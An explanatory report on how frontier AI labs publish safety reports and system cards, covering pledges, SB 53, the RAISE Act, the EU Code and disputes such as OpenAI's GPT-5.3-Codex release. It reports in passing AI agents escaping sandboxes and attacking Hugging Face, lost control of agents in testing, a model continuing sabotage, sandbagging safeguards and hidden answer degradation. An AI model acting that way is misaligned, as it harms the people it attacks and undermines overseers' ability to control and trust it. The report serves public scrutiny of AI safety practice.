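In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were among the companies that voluntarily committed at the White House to publish a report with each major public release of a model more powerful than the existing state of the art. Each report should include "the safety evaluations conducted", significant limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing (quoted in Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). xAI, which launched that same month, wasn't part of the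 group.

All five labs signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They promised to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of their safety evaluations, and to explain what part outsiders such as governments and academics play in assessing risks. A broad exception lets a lab withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society, though the lab should still share the details with its home government. Anthropic's refusal to publish its full measures of how much AI speeds up its research, for example, could fit this exception.

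Neither pledge sets a deadline or a minimum length, so the labs' own policies matter more in practice:

- **Anthropic** publishes a card with each major release, and its policy requires a risk analysis for a significantly more capable model.
- **OpenAI** promised in the April 2025 version of its safety framework to publish the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for releasing a model, for major deployments.
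- **Google** promised less in Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), where it limits the detailed technical report to "once per model family’s release". Google DeepMind also tells readers of its frontier safety page that they can find the "full results" of its evaluations in separate safety reports.
- **Meta** has made its clearest promises jointly with other companies, in the White House and Seoul commitments.
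- **xAI** wrote in xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) that it was "committed to mitigating their risks", meaning those of its models, through tests and safeguards. This is a promise to do safety work, and it leaves open how much of that work xAI will publish.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a "transparency report" by the day they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The basic contents are easy to provide and include the release date, the model's supported languages and intended uses, and a way to contact the company.

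Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must add summaries of how they assessed catastrophic risks, what they found, how far outside evaluators were involved and what else they did under their safety framework. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A lab can put all of this in its system card.

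The law's biggest change is that a large developer must publish a framework and comply with it, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about doing so. Promises that a lab could once have dropped quietly are now enforceable, but the lab still writes them. It can also weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same publication rules as California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to amend it. The amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026, bring the act into line with California's law and take effect on January 1, 2027, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

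The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a recognised way to show it meets its duties under the AI Act. In 2025, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 1, 2026 | In force from January 1, 2027 | Published in July 2025; voluntary |
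| What the public gets | The safety framework, and a release report with summaries of risk assessments | Much the same as in California | Summaries of the framework and the model report, if needed to assess or reduce serious risks |
| What only regulators get | Summaries of risks from models used inside the company; incident reports | The same | The full framework and model report; incident reports |
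| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Disclosure rule on routing or fallback | None | None | None |

In all three systems, regulators receive information that the public doesn't. Both states exempt incident reports and assessments of internal use from their public records laws. California will publish only anonymised totals of incidents, starting in 2027. Companies may also redact what they publish, for example to protect trade secrets or security, but the two states require them to describe what kind of information they removed and why.

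### Do the laws cover routing and fallback?

The two state laws may indirectly cover safety fallbacks. If a lab's framework calls for safeguards against cyberattacks and the lab relies on fallback to provide them, fallback is one of the "other steps taken" that its report must summarise. But the summary can be very short, and the half-sentence in OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex card about sending some traffic to a less capable model would probably be enough.

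Routing for speed and switching models at a usage limit have nothing to do with catastrophic risk, so a lab could leave both out of its report. Neither state's disclosure rules require a lab to tell users when a switch happens. Anthropic's original hidden safeguard would probably have satisfied those rules, because Anthropic described it in the system card on the day of release.

The EU code comes closest to addressing hidden degradation, but it permits the practice. Its examples of acceptable safeguards include training a model to refuse certain requests or to give unhelpful answers, and it doesn't require the company to tell users when an answer is deliberately unhelpful.

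### Late, missing and thin cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a card. On April 2, a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming". Nolan and Kahn reported that Google had still not published any a week later. They also noted that OpenAI published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after launching the tool.

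When Google's card did appear, a governance expert called it meager, according to Fortune. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology worried about Google's plan to publish a full report only once per model family, because a version that Google later adapts for coding or cybersecurity can behave very differently from the original. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI had a fair argument, because the White House pledge covers only models that advance the state of the art. But this also leaves each company to decide which of its models qualify.

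xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and researchers at rival labs soon complained that it had no card. The card that xAI eventually published has the date August 20. That same month, xAI published a new safety policy and then released another model, Grok Code Fast 1, in violation of it, as Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, reported from company documents. By April 2026, xAI was doing better on paper. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) follows the company's own framework and covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control.

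Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) dates from May, so another complaint against Google in July 2026, that Gemini 3.5 had no card, was wrong. But the card is only seven pages long, and nine of its entries, including those on training data, known limitations and safety policies, refer readers to the card for the older Gemini 3 Flash. Readers have to open a third card, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, to read about risks and safeguards.

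Google reports the automated safety results only as changes from the older model. The text safety figure, for example, is −3.9%, which Google counts as an improvement. Readers can't tell from these figures how often the new model breaks the rules.

To assess Gemini 3.5 Flash for catastrophic risks, Google relied mostly on its tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was more capable overall. It ran additional tests only for cyber, and concluded that Gemini 3.5 Flash was unlikely to reach any of its danger thresholds. Anthropic has made a similar argument for some of its own models. In November 2025, Google had published a separate report for an earlier model, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), but its frontier safety page listed no such report for Gemini 3.5, so the critics were right that Google had published less than before.

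Google published much more for its next major model, Gemini 4 Argon. Dragan and Popa (2026) introduced the company's approach on October 13 in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from the same month, has more than 90 pages, over three times the length of the Gemini 3 card from a year earlier. It includes sections on outside testing, attempts to get past the safeguards, and loss of control.

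The timing suggests that pressure works, but it doesn't show which kind, because by October Google had faced a California law, the EU code and public criticism. It also had a more dangerous model to explain.

### Did OpenAI break SB 53?

The first public test of SB 53 came within six weeks, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Under its safety framework, OpenAI won't release a model with a "High" cyber rating until it has put safeguards in place (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*). The dispute was over safeguards meant to stop the model itself from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. Nobody disputed that OpenAI had safeguards against misuse by customers.

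The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required this second set of safeguards and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company conceded its framework's wording was ambiguous. OpenAI said it had clarified the intended meaning in the system card, which says that a model needs these safeguards only if it can also work independently over long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex could not.

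The Midas Project replied that OpenAI had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, and that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global rankings for completing tasks on its own. The group also argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

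OpenAI had subpoenaed both critics during its lawsuit with Elon Musk. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said it wanted to uncover possible ties to competitors. This history is a reason to check the critics' claims carefully, which anyone can do by comparing the framework with the card.

OpenAI's weakest point is the timing. A rule constrains a company very little if the company can announce what the rule means in the same document that announces the release. SB 53 has a good-faith exception for a company's statements, but not for its separate duty to comply with the framework, so even a sincere misreading might be a violation. If the framework did allow OpenAI's reading, OpenAI didn't violate it.

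No ruling or penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex had become public by early December, and the California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the possible violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. He said companies must "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan" of their choice and be honest about it.

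California sued OpenAI on November 16 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its rules on public nuisance, and mentions neither SB 53 nor GPT-5.3-Codex. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law's reporting duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm.

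In the lawsuit, the state also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). It alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public. If that is correct, the public knew about at most a third of them. Other companies' published lists may also be incomplete, since OpenAI publishes more than most labs.

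The Unfair Competition Law bans unfair and fraudulent business practices in general, so it may be more useful than SB 53 to a customer who paid for one model and received another. California's lawsuit isn't about that situation, though.

### The man who led OpenAI's safety reports

On October 3, 2026, David Robinson announced his resignation from OpenAI in an essay in The Atlantic. He had spent three and a half years there and led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and called for them to work with the rigour of a nuclear plant.

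Robinson mainly criticized OpenAI's habit of releasing a product, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He wrote that this method "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow with the abilities of the systems. He also cited the Hugging Face attack, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which quotes the essay from TechCrunch's report. He repeated that the "culture is broken" in an interview on American public radio (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

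In these accounts, Robinson doesn't accuse OpenAI of publishing false reports. His departure suggests that a company can produce accurate, detailed cards while the person in charge of them thinks it is moving dangerously fast. He is only one employee, and others who stayed may disagree, but he knew both the documents and the decisions behind them, which very few outsiders do.

### Does openness show commitment?

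People often treat a good system card as a sign that a lab takes safety seriously. The reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Disclosure is costly.
2. A lab bears the cost only if it cares about safety.
3. So fuller disclosure shows a stronger commitment to safety.

Publishing bad news exposes a lab to criticism. Anthropic's paragraph about its hidden safeguard led to a public apology, and the Midas Project drew on OpenAI's card for its allegation. Good news costs little to publish once a lab has run the tests. The large expenses that companies mention are mostly for things other than publishing. In August 2026, OpenAI said that stronger security for training and testing its models had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Describing those measures in a card costs far less than building them, so a lab that wants to look careful has an incentive to spend on the description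 instead.

The second premise is the weakest, because labs have several other reasons to publish, the most obvious now being the law. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all labs are seriously committed to safety, and that 90% of those labs and 30% of the others would publish a card voluntarily. Seeing a card then raises the chance that a lab is committed from 50% to 75%. If a law pushes the two publication rates up to 98% and 95%, seeing a card raises the chance only to 51%. A card that merely meets SB 53 is therefore very weak evidence about its publisher's motives.

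Marketing is another reason. When OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex as a high cyber risk, it was also telling customers that the model was extremely good with code. Regulation can also help a lab commercially. Last year OpenAI lobbied against SB 53, but in August it asked California to make the law stricter. Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, said that the extra costs could form a "moat" against smaller competitors, but that the protections might still be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

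Staff and money also affect what a lab can publish. A small developer with two safety researchers can't write 300 pages, even if it is committed to disclosure. Google has far more resources and could easily have published more than seven pages on Gemini 3.5 Flash. Hiring people to test models and write reports is some evidence of commitment, but that commitment can be temporary. OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in 2023 with a pledge of 20% of the company's computing power, then dissolved the team in May 2024, according to The Next Web.

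Even if both premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because they would show only that a lab that discloses cares to some degree, not that a lab that discloses twice as much cares more. A lab can also honestly report a weak safeguard. OpenAI disclosed that one of its older APIs lacks the monitoring that GPT-6 Astra has elsewhere, which is useful to know but doesn't protect anyone using that API.

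A lab that discloses a lot can also lower its standards. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Anthropic publishes the longest cards and got the institute's best grade for sharing information.

### The best defence of the argument

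Even if disclosure in general does not show a lab's commitment, some disclosures are hard to explain by law or marketing because they are unflattering, specific enough for outsiders to check, and more than any rule requires. For example, Anthropic had no legal duty to publish the UK AI Security Institute's finding that Mythos 5 continued sabotage more often than older models. A lab that plans to fix its problems loses less by revealing them than a lab that plans to ignore them, so such disclosures are evidence of commitment, though not proof.

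Samadi, in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, offers a good test for a system card. An outsider should be able to follow the reasoning from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards, and finally to the risk that remains. A candid and detailed card can still fail this test.

The defender can also argue that disclosure matters more as a constraint on a lab that may lack good intentions than as a sign of good intentions. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework only because OpenAI had published both the framework and the card. SB 53 strengthens this constraint, since a materially false statement about catastrophic risk can now lead to a penalty. That makes a card's contents more believable, even though the law makes the card's existence weaker evidence of commitment.

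This defence complicates comparisons between labs. When KQED published its article, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had disclosed that a model had escaped from a test environment. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may have had no such incidents or may not have disclosed them, so a count of published failures would favour labs that don't report theirs.
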